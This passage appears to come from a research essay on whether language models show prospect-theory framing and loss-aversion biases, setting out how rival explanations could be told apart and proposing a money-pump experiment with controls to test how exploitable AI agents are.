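When a model's choice changes because outcomes are worded as losses instead of gains, the model may really value outcomes as gains and losses, as prospect theory describes. It may instead be imitating the way people write about such choices. Payne (2025) favours this explanation in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, holding that models acquired the bias when they acquired human language. Another possibility is that the model recalls the disease problem and its usual answers from the many books and papers that contain them. Or its answers may vary with any change in wording.

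These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the test:

| Change to the test | Gain-loss valuation | Imitation of human text | Recall of a famous item | Noise from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase each version | Effect stays | Effect mostly stays | Effect may fade | Choices shift in no fixed direction |
| Use new topics, amounts and odds | Effect stays | Effect stays where people show it | Effect disappears | Choices shift in no fixed direction |
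| Move the starting balance, without words for gain or loss | Effect stays | Effect probably weakens | Effect disappears | No consistent effect |

Noise alone probably doesn't explain Chandramouli and Gernand's results, because all six models shifted in the same direction. It is harder to rule out that the models were recalling the disease problem. All the scenarios keep its structure, with 600 units and a sure option that saves a third of them, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that they can't test whether a model had seen the exact scenarios before.

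The shifting estimates of λ are evidence against a stable gain-loss valuation, at least in the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Simple imitation of people doesn't explain all the results either, since people don't rate gains more strongly than losses in the task that Marks and Vollberg adapted, and people ask more for a mug than they would pay for one. Payne also gave models a purely mathematical version of the choice, which helps isolate the role of language.

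The test in the last row of the table would be the most informative. A researcher could tell an agent that its balance yesterday was 1,000 or 2,000, then list today's options only as final balances. The researcher would repeat this with unfamiliar amounts and several paraphrases, and fit a value function to half of the choices. If the function predicted the other half, including the reversals, gain-loss valuation would be the best explanation. A model that imitates people closely enough could also pass the test, but it could be exploited in the same way.

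### An experiment with holdings and fees

To test exploitability directly, researchers would have to give an agent something to lose. It could hold credits that it needs for a later task, and researchers could measure its losses by how well it does that task. The agent would also need memory that persists between sessions.

For the redescription pump, the agent would start with an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 credits. In one session, the exploiter would describe the options as gains and offer to swap the gamble for a sure 1,500 credits, for a fee. In the next, it would describe them as losses and offer to swap back for another fee. The fees would start at one credit and rise until the agent refused. For the trade cycle, the agent would hold three or more resources that it needs, and the exploiter would offer swaps like those in the three-good cycle. Both tests would measure what the agent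 has left after several rounds.

An agent that answers at random or agrees to everything would also lose credits, so the experiment needs controls. One is to run each pump backwards, with the exploiter offering the sure amount under loss wording, the gamble under gain wording, and the swaps in reverse. An agent with a gain-loss valuation should refuse, while one that pays equally often in both directions is answering at random or agreeing to everything. The experimenter could also ask for a fee in exchange for nothing, which would identify an agent that accepts offers just to be helpful.

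What the agent can see should also vary between sessions. In some it would see a full record of its past trades, in others only its current holdings, and in others a statement of final balances beside each offer. If the record alone stopped the losses, Goldstein's exception for a running conversation would extend to agents with memory. Developers would have a simple safeguard if stating the final balances stopped the losses.

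A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment of this kind, and no real money pump of any sort run on a language-model agent. The nearest precedent is in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), which adapts Knetsch's exchange test. A system built on Claude 3 and Llama 3 played a member of the Aché, an indigenous people of Paraguay. It received one of two food items and then an offer to exchange it for the other. The food was imaginary, and the system got only one offer, which can't complete a cycle.
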